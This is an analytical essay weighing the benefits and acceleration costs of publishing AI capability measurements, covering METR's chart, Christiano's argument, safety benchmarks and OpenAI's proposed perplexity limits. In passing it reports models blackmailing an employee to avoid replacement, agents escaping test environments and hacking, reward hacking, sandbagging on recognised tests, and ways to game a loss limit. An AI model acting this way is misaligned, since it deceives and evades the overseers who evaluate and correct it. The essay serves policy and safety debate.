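In 2026 a critic who had written one of METR's own tasks argued that measuring general capabilities now does more harm than good. According to the critic, safety researchers use METR's chart to plan their work, but the most widely read pieces that cite it pay no more attention to safety than other writing about AI does. One of those pieces was Sequoia's call to bet on the curve. Venture capitalists tend to copy each other, so the critic thought it likely that the chart had attracted more investment. The public uses AI every day and already has a fair, if slightly dated, idea of what it can do. The critic concluded that the chart shifts power from the public to companies, investors and governments.

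The premise that daily use is enough to teach the public what AI can do weakens this argument, because daily use should then teach investors too, and they can also question the founders of AI companies and look at their accounts. Counting prominent citations doesn't show who learned something new. The critic accepts that governments seem to learn from the chart and may well use it better than companies do. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of research on what AI can do and what dangers it poses. A civil servant who reads that report probably has fewer other ways to learn what AI can do than a partner at Sequoia.

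A METR researcher, speaking personally, has responded to a similar worry, that long programming and research tasks are among the last things one would want AI companies to compete on. The researcher accepted that any prominent measure will create some hype when hype is already intense, but argued that the companies already believed AI could soon improve itself and were openly working towards it, while the public did not believe it. On this view, the chart's main effect is to show outsiders what insiders already think. Like Christiano, the researcher thought this benefit well outweighed the harm.

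The claim about what companies believed is well supported. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, says METR concentrated on software partly because the dangers it worries about depend on software skills, and partly because developers were already focusing on them. So METR followed the companies' direction at least as much as it set it. The faster growth of 2024 also supports this, since it came before the chart existed.

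Anthropic's behaviour hints at which information companies consider valuable to competitors. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the aim was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. A company protecting its lead has many reasons to withhold details, but Anthropic would presumably have objected to a summary of how fast AI was moving as well if it had thought the summary would help competitors much.

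The METR researcher also described what we would see if the chart's main effect were to attract investment. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working independently, businesses would choose AI suppliers by time horizon, and company plans would surface that aimed for a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. The researcher took the absence of such signs as evidence that the harm is small. Apart from the internal plans, which companies rarely disclose, these signs would be hard to miss if the effect were dominant. But a venture capitalist who invests a tenth more in AI after seeing the chart would produce none of them. Their absence rules out a large effect on how companies and their customers behave, but it is only weak evidence against a moderate effect on investors.

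METR made several choices to discourage a race. The researcher said that the original paper and website do not colour the models by company, that METR publishes no leaderboard, and that it keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the measurement. The paper discusses risks in several places, and METR has added caveats and follow-up studies. It could go further by publishing less often, seeking less publicity or deliberately building a worse benchmark, but the researcher found none of these options appealing at present.

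METR's choices about presentation are easy to undo. It names every model and releases its data, so a journalist can turn the chart into a ranking in a few minutes. METR added new models on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, and each time the press had another chance to announce a leader. But METR does not promise to test every important model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. A company can't count on getting a result in time for a launch, so the chart is less useful for advertising than a test the company can run itself.

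Private tasks are a stronger safeguard, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. For most models, leaving out the public ones changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine, since the model is unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem in several of those tasks. Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a company from training on similar work, but companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway.

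In the same discussion, an employee of an AI company said that the influence of benchmarks on such companies was exaggerated, because the leading developers have hundreds of millions of users, and a typical user choosing between two products doesn't know or care about benchmark scores. The employee acknowledged that the company had reasons to care about long tasks, and about AI research in particular, but said that those reasons had nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

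That remark comes from an insider whose company has an interest in the answer, and it fits poorly with the dozens of benchmark scores developers put in their announcements in 2025. It is more believable about long tasks, because agents that can finish a day's work are worth a great deal to a company that sells them. But the remark concerns users, and the critic's argument was about investors. A fund deciding whether to invest a billion dollars in an AI company is much more likely than a typical user to have seen METR's chart.

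## Is the information worth the acceleration?

Publishing what AI systems can do might speed up AI and still be worthwhile if it helps people avoid a disaster. Paul Christiano made this case in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, was deciding how much to publish about its tests of language-model agents, and Christiano wanted it to publish more. He focused on the risk that AI systems escape human control, because the people most worried about this were also the most likely to think that measurement does harm.

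### Who learns from a published test

Christiano expected companies to take too few precautions if they underestimated their own models. How carefully a company should guard a model against theft, for example, depends on how much damage a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company could fail if it wrongly believed that its model couldn't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to dangerous abilities, but they need test results to know that those abilities exist, unless an AI system first does something spectacular, such as taking over a data centre. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

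The same results reach investors and rival developers, but he thought they would react less, since developers already knew what their models could do and shortages limited what extra money could buy. He thought policy, in governments and inside companies, depended more on consensus and clarity. An executive can defend a reckless plan as long as some respectable experts think the models are weak, and good measurements make such a plan harder to defend.

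Putting these together, he made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% and better information cuts it by a quarter, to 15%. By his ratio, the acceleration adds back 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so sharing is clearly worthwhile. But both the benefit and the harm are guesses. If he overestimated the benefit threefold and underestimated the harm threefold, the true ratio is between 0.6 and 1.1, and sharing either does net harm or roughly breaks even.

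### Days gained now and days repaid later

Christiano estimated the harm from acceleration to be so small partly because he expected slower progress later to make up for some of the lost time. He also thought the later time would be more valuable, because researchers would have dangerous systems to study and many more people would be working on the problem.

Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now gives back r days later, and that each of those later days is worth v of today's. The net effect, measured in today's days, is

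rv − 1.

Christiano's best guesses, r = 0.5 and v = 2, give a result of exactly zero. He puts r between 0 and 0.9, and the result changes sign within that range.

| Days repaid (r) | Later days worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
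| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At v = 2, his range runs from losing a whole day to gaining most of one. A higher v makes acceleration look better, and he thought a higher v was plausible for policy work. He valued a day of policy work in 2023 at much more than two days a few years earlier, and expected that value to double several more times. If later days are worth no more than today's, acceleration is a net loss unless the whole day is recovered later.

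The top row covers Christiano's point that r could be negative. Across all kinds of progress, r must average zero, since speeding up everything by one day brings the future one day closer. It is above average in areas that investors have neglected and below average in areas they already fund heavily. He put r well below zero for improvements in the quality and quantity of chips. By this reasoning, a trend chart that leads investors to fund chip factories brings the future closer by more than a day for each day gained, while a test that helps programmers improve a neglected kind of software might not bring it closer at all.

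To illustrate how a later slowdown could offset early acceleration, he imagined that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would now be safer, because developers would already have used up the cheap ways of scaling and further progress would be slower and easier to regulate. Others had told him that early success instead creates momentum and speeds up later progress. He believed that the previous ten years of AI supported his view but admitted that the question was not simple. The slowdown also has to come before AI systems escape control; otherwise r is zero, whatever the economics.

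### The premises in 2026

Christiano worried less about speeding up agents than about speeding up other kinds of AI, because he expected agents to be unusually safe. The agents of 2023 divided a goal into steps that a person could read, and a language model chose each step much as a person would. He thought they might become as useful as people before developers saw any serious reward hacking. One reader replied with a prediction that developers would instead train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them very hard to align. Christiano answered that such training would probably improve performance only slightly.

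The reader was right about the training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a main source of progress, and models learned to cheat their graders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that OpenAI's agents began to break out of their test environments in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. That September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that companies train agents to maximize reward. He thought the recent incidents showed that such agents might really seek power and hide what they had done.

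These events don't directly refute his original claim, which was about agents built from readable steps. He may still be right that such agents are safer than equally capable systems of another design. But developers mostly built the other kind, so he can no longer count extra safety as a benefit of accelerating agents.

In 2023 Christiano worried that companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents, which would leave many easy improvements for later. Leading companies now budget billions for agent training environments. By his rule about heavily funded areas, r should have fallen, perhaps to zero or below. The value of waiting has probably fallen as well. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if companies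 don't slow down. If the dangerous period is that close, the days we have now are already the valuable ones, and v is near 1.

With r = 0 and v = 1, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of a full day. Suppose that in 2023 he had put the net loss at a fifth of a day, based on r = 0.4 and v = 2. The loss would now be five times as large, and if the benefits of sharing had stayed the same, his ratio would have fallen from between 5 and 10 to between 1 and 2.

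Christiano has become much less relaxed about the speed of AI progress. He told Patel that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of this work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He still believes in openness, and his September statement calls on developers to share evidence about the risks and how well their safeguards work. He wrote it on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the foundation also put him on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. These roles give him some power to act on the statement, but also tie him to one of the developers.

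It is harder to judge whether the benefits have grown or shrunk. In 2023 Christiano expected information to matter most over the next few years, while AI could still surprise people, and thought dangerous abilities would become obvious later. Nobody now needs a benchmark to learn that agents can hack. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him calling it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. That is still a question about capabilities, but an ordinary leaderboard can't answer it.

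### What AI safety researchers thought

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior grant-maker at a foundation, was preparing to fund research measuring what language-model agents could do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but believed its benefits would outweigh that harm. But if many funders can each start a project alone, the most optimistic one will start it even when the rest think it harmful, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. To check whether she was that funder, she wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing extreme risks from AI. She tried to include academics, employees of AI companies, policy experts and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI.

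Thirty of the 47 people replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. They were less comfortable than these figures suggest, since only 16 had liked the plan on first instinct and 11 had felt torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, a majority would still have been in favour.

The way Cotra ran the survey is a bigger problem. One reader objected that an independent party should have done it. Cotra had a lot of influence over AI safety funding, chose the 47 people herself, opened her email with "I want to launch" and did not make the survey anonymous. Someone who hoped for a grant might well have softened a "no" to "no idea", or not replied. Cotra was also married to Christiano, whose organisation included ARC Evals, though she disclosed this and barred ARC Evals from applying. These pressures probably made the result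 look more favourable, but they are unlikely to have turned a hostile group into one with a single mild opponent. The survey is decent evidence that many people who feared AI supported this particular plan in 2023. They had no data on how much such tests speed up AI, so their agreement doesn't make Christiano's ratio any more certain.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. He thought tests could create a "false sense of security" by missing the real problems. Even if tests found the problems, he said, nobody had a workable plan for responding. He expected developers either to train away the warning signs and carry on, or to realise they were in deep trouble and switch to a very different approach. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities, enforced with tests.

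The worry about false security has become more serious. In an 80,000 Hours interview, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, described how a model that reasons at length before answering could recognise one of METR's tests and deliberately do a mediocre job. She thought this fairly unlikely, but the result would look the same as a harmless model's. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was telling an audience that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. Much of the benefit in his 2023 argument came from correcting people who underestimate AI, but if models hide their abilities, published results will encourage that mistake.

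Soares was too pessimistic about whether labs would slow down. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. But they did so after a wave of incidents, and it is unclear whether test results alone would have persuaded them.

### Epoch AI's trade-off

Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, has repeatedly had to decide whether to publish its work. Soon after its launch in 2022, it described a policy under which any employee could object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss the work and withhold it if they thought the harm outweighed the benefit. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted outsiders. They shared some unpublished work privately.

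By then the staff had held three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantial change. At least three other times, they had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a subject. So the policy had some effect, mostly before drafts were finished. When asked whether its work might create enthusiasm for larger models, Epoch AI answered that talking about scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, because their incentives were already huge.

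Epoch AI's director later accepted a greater risk of acceleration. Writing in a personal capacity, he said the organization was willing to publish work that "plausibly" speeds up AI development, such as FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training, because reliable evidence improves public debate and decisions. This is consistent with the earlier answer, because talk about scaling could speed up AI mainly by attracting money, whereas FrontierMath gives developers something to test and train on.

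The critic who prompted this statement complained more broadly that Epoch AI was telling investors how much money AI could make and which bottlenecks to work around, and was building benchmarks for developers to aim at. The critic also objected that its staff could talk on a podcast about AI replacing workers within 5 to 10 years without mentioning the danger. Anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI would consider all of this harmful. Another commenter replied that listeners to such a specialised podcast already know the arguments about risk, and that Epoch AI does its job by showing where AI is going.

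Epoch AI's director replied that he had become more sceptical of the risks and would have liked development to go slightly faster, partly so that his parents and friends could benefit, though he was nervous about holding this view. Epoch AI's managers had chosen not to discuss the risks publicly because the staff disagreed about them and the evidence seemed too weak. He also said that staff at an important funder had praised the group's study of algorithmic progress because they used it directly in their forecasts.

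A policy of weighing harm against benefit therefore depends on who does the weighing. Someone who would like AI to arrive slightly sooner will withhold less than Christiano would today, even if they agree about how much a publication speeds things up. An outsider who shares Christiano's fears therefore has little reason to be reassured by the policy. People can also move from measuring AI to helping build it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* introduces Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had been running Epoch AI, as the founders of a new company. That company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI agents. They might have started it without Epoch AI, but such a business needs experience in making good tests.

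### Rules that depend on measurement

If the benefits are real, we would expect laws and safety policies to use the measurements, and some do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Gopher's. This threshold makes sense only because the amount of computation used in training roughly predicts a model's ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between the two among language models that had only been through pretraining.

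A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a developer reaches some level of performance with 10²⁵ operations, another could reach it with about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below a threshold set at 10²⁵. Regulators need measurements of capability to notice when this happens.

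Companies use capability thresholds in their own policies, promising that if a model can do something dangerous, they will improve security or stop training more powerful models. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked in 2023, calls these "if-then commitments". They appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because those people can still agree on what to do if it does. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. But Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that the tests weren't good enough to support such commitments. They could sometimes show that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but a high score was rarely convincing evidence that it could cause serious harm.

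At least one threshold has changed a company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and safeguards because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien report that in 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and the next month announced Project Glasswing, an effort to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. In both cases the company learned about the danger by working on its own model, so a public leaderboard probably didn't prompt either decision.

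Governments have made more use of public research. Open Philanthropy reports that British and American government evaluators tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using Cybench (a set of hacking problems), LAB-Bench (a biology benchmark), and tasks from METR. Some of these were funded in the grant round that Cotra's survey asked about. This shows that the grants produced tests officials wanted, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI changed or delayed a model because of the results.

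Good information doesn't guarantee good policy either. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, by which time models had become much more capable.

These uses don't all require publication.

| Use | What people need to know | Who has to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in a law | Operations used in a training run | The developer and the regulator |
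| Company's capability threshold | Results on tests of dangerous skills | The company, and someone outside who can check |
| Government testing before release | How the model does on difficult private tests | The evaluator and the company |
| Public debate about new laws | A trend that non-specialists can follow | Everybody |

Christiano's argument is strongest for the last row, because voters and legislators can't respond to results they never see. That row also has the least evidence, since no one has shown that a particular law passed because of a benchmark or a trend chart. The better-documented decisions support testing models much more clearly than they support publishing the scores.

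### Safety tests that measure capability

A safety benchmark might provide useful information without accelerating capabilities, because it rewards developers for making models safer. Ren and colleagues checked how often such benchmarks measure something different from general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and rescaled them so that no benchmark would dominate. They then found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capability score.

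Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If n models have no tied ranks and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.9, and reversing the order gives −1. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675.

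| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
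| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. The information from these benchmarks isn't worth much acceleration, because they give developers the same target as a capability test and policymakers learn little from them that they couldn't learn from one.

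Ren and colleagues reverse the WMDP score so that knowing less about dangerous subjects counts as better. More capable models then get worse scores, which is why Ren and colleagues regard the benchmark as safe from this misuse. Without the reversal, WMDP is a capability test, and its scores have a 0.88 correlation with capability. It is informative about risk because it measures dangerous knowledge, but that also means it could be a harmful target. A company that wants to show that its model can't help terrorists would try to lower the knowledge score, while someone who wants a model that knows about dangerous biology could use the same questions to raise it.

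The correlations may partly reflect model size, because the models ranged from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters, and large models do better than tiny ones at almost everything. Among models of similar size, a safety benchmark might measure differences that general capability doesn't explain. A high correlation also doesn't prove that work on the benchmark improves general capability, because a developer might find a way to make a model more truthful without making it more capable. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend remeasuring the correlations as training methods change.

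A test maker can sometimes remove the influence of capability by changing the scoring rule. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and always gives its confidence as 90%, while model B answers 60% correctly and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, penalises A by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because A answers more questions correctly. A rule that counts only the gap between confidence and accuracy gives both a perfect score. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the second kind of rule had a correlation of only 0.20. To do well under the second rule, a developer has to make the model report its uncertainty more accurately, since increasing its knowledge won't be enough.

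### Sharing with fewer people

Testers could also show their results only to governments and AI companies. In the simplest version, a company shares its tests for dangerous abilities with rivals and trusted evaluators, and publishes a small random sample so that outsiders can judge their quality. This would keep most of the questions out of future training data and avoid exciting investors with the results.

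Cotra, who now works on METR's investigations, says that people who tried to set up a private exchange of safety evidence between companies found it very difficult, because telling a competitor the details is socially and legally awkward. Researchers at AI companies have told her that they learn about each other's methods mainly from public papers and reports. Private sharing also leaves out scientists outside AI companies. They would suffer from a disaster like everyone else but have less to gain from speed, so she expects them to favour stricter standards. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, no one can tell whether it did a good job.

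These are good reasons to publish evidence about safeguards and incidents, but they apply less to general capability scores. A company that learns how a rival monitors its agents can run its own more safely, though it may also be able to deploy them sooner. Learning which training method produced a jump in ability mostly helps the company catch up.

Secrecy may also keep information from the public without keeping it from rivals. In a discussion about whether AI companies should publish their internal results, one writer pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but had come to believe they would race as hard as they could anyway. Another participant answered that American companies probably don't spy on each other that well, so published results could show them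 which research to pursue and help them raise money. If the first writer is right about rivals, keeping capabilities secret doesn't slow anyone down and only keeps the public uninformed.

Some testers publish less detail instead of informing fewer people. In 2023 ARC Evals reported how many of the agents it had tested completed each task, but not each agent's results, which made it harder to rank the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 systems, avoids comparing developers and withholds the details of high-risk tasks. It reports that models now complete half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. That is enough for a minister to see the danger, but a developer can't train on it. Investors can still see the trend, so this approach does much more to prevent targeting and training than to prevent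 hype.

Tests of bad behaviour might be less attractive to investors. Anthropic once placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced, and some did. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have a vivid example for policymakers who had never thought about the problem. Companies seem unlikely to compete for the top score on that test. But a scenario chosen for its effect on policymakers is weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, and officials who rely on it could misjudge the risk in either direction.

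## Can a published measure be used to slow development down?

A published measure could slow AI development directly if developers agreed to stop whenever it reached a certain value. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested such an arrangement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of pretraining loss, and use it in shared safety standards. Within two weeks Anthropic released its own figures and explained why it thought a limit on loss would not be enough.

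### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki believes that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of data, and that later methods mainly make use of that intelligence. If so, a falling loss should be an early sign of new abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest public model, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

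*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. In that range, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about one half on average. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

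Pachocki also expects the main ways of checking models to work less well as loss falls. These include chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to these monitors. No developer would cross the limit before the milestone was reached, and after that they would agree on the next limit.

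He admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. A loss curve, like METR's chart, doesn't reveal how a model was trained, so publishing it probably did little harm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the losses plotted against computing power. Rivals could then have seen how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. OpenAI's chart plots the losses only against dates, but it could still steer rivals back towards pretraining, which had received less attention than reinforcement learning for two years.

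### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He had led the 2020 study of scaling laws that persuaded developers to build very large models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's losses in return.

A month earlier, Anthropic had removed most of the informative evidence from METR's assessment of its research because that evidence could help rivals. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator with no inside information who suspected that the removed evidence included loss figures. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to reveal something it had just chosen to hide. Four days before Anthropic published, Mowshowitz had also called on it to do so.

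*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports many of the numbers. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
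| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, far lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, though it is clearly not the better model. One reason for the mismatch, as Davidmanheim points out, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two equally good models read the same 6,000 characters and each has a total loss of 988. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.49. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.165 for both.

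That adjustment works only if both companies use the same test text. OpenAI's sample came from its own private code, and a model that has read more code of that kind will predict it better without being more capable at other work. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses exam questions, rather than loss on a fixed text, to compare models trained on different data. In its small experiments, better data since 2019 had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs, so differences in data are too large to ignore.

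Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI did not correct even its own curve for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which splits text differently from GPT-4's. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the chart would understate progress between the two models. He also mentions that the test sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it was.

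Mowshowitz thinks the numbers are useful even if outsiders can compare only models from the same company. Such comparisons can show whether progress has sped up, but they aren't enough to set a common limit. Companies could agree that none of them may lower its loss more than, say, 5% below its current best. Using a percentage cancels out differences in token counts, but it would also keep the companies in their current order, which those behind would probably not accept. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, as they write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

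### The case against relying on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It doesn't reflect later training, companies can manipulate it, and capping it would push them towards reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the first problem. Their losses differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 149 for capability and GPT-4o scores 127. Most of that difference in capability came after pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI's public index, which uses its own set of scores, ranks the three models in the same order, with GPT-4o at 128.8, GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o3 at 147.1.

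Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal, and his limits would also use measurements besides loss. Mowshowitz thinks loss misses at least half the picture. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. By contrast, 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss began to fall 4 to 10 times faster in 2026 without a comparable speed-up in the capability index. A regulator could not confidently estimate either measure from the other.

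Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never uses the letter Z gives every word containing one a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that easily, but a milder trick would be enough. If a model put 5% of its probability on nonsense at every step, each correct token's probability would be multiplied by 0.95, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.69 would then score 0.74 and appear well short of Pachocki's danger zone. Later training could presumably remove the nonsense.

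Companies could also raise the loss without meaning to cheat, for example through two changes Kaplan mentions: adjusting the learning rate near the end of training, or using a training objective other than predicting the next token. He argues that a worse loss would do almost no harm to a company's business because customers aren't paying for low loss. To lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to discover a lie. Davidmanheim had argued in November that, deliberate sabotage aside, loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues agree that it is at least more concrete than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They want auditors who can read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company has hidden.

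The third problem is that a developer that could not improve its pretrained models would train smaller ones with much more reinforcement learning, even if every company reported honestly. Kaplan thinks this is more dangerous, because one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments. He compares four models that went through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. On this evidence, a stronger pretrained model learns good behaviour more easily.

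The evidence is weak, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the tests. OpenAI fears the opposite, that stronger pretrained models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI's data show this happening, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and neither is a neutral judge of the rule, because it would bind them both.

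### What a company does when it reaches the limit

How much a limit on loss slows development depends on where the effort goes. In a hypothetical company, six teams work on pretraining and four on reinforcement learning, and each team adds one point a year to the company's capability score. A limit on loss stops all gains from pretraining for a year. The limit then ends, and everyone returns to their old work.

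| What the six pretraining teams do | Points gained in the first year | Total after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, because there is no limit | 10 | 20 |
| Work on safety | 4 | 14 |
| Move to reinforcement learning, where they add half as much | 7 | 17 |
| Move to reinforcement learning and add as much as before | 10 | 20 |
| Prepare better pretraining methods for later | 4 | 20 |

If the six teams work on safety, the limit delays the company by about seven months. If they move to reinforcement learning and contribute half as much as before, the delay is about three and a half months, but the model they build depends more on the kind of training Kaplan distrusts, so the slower path could be more dangerous. If they contribute as much as before, the limit changes the direction of research without delaying the company.

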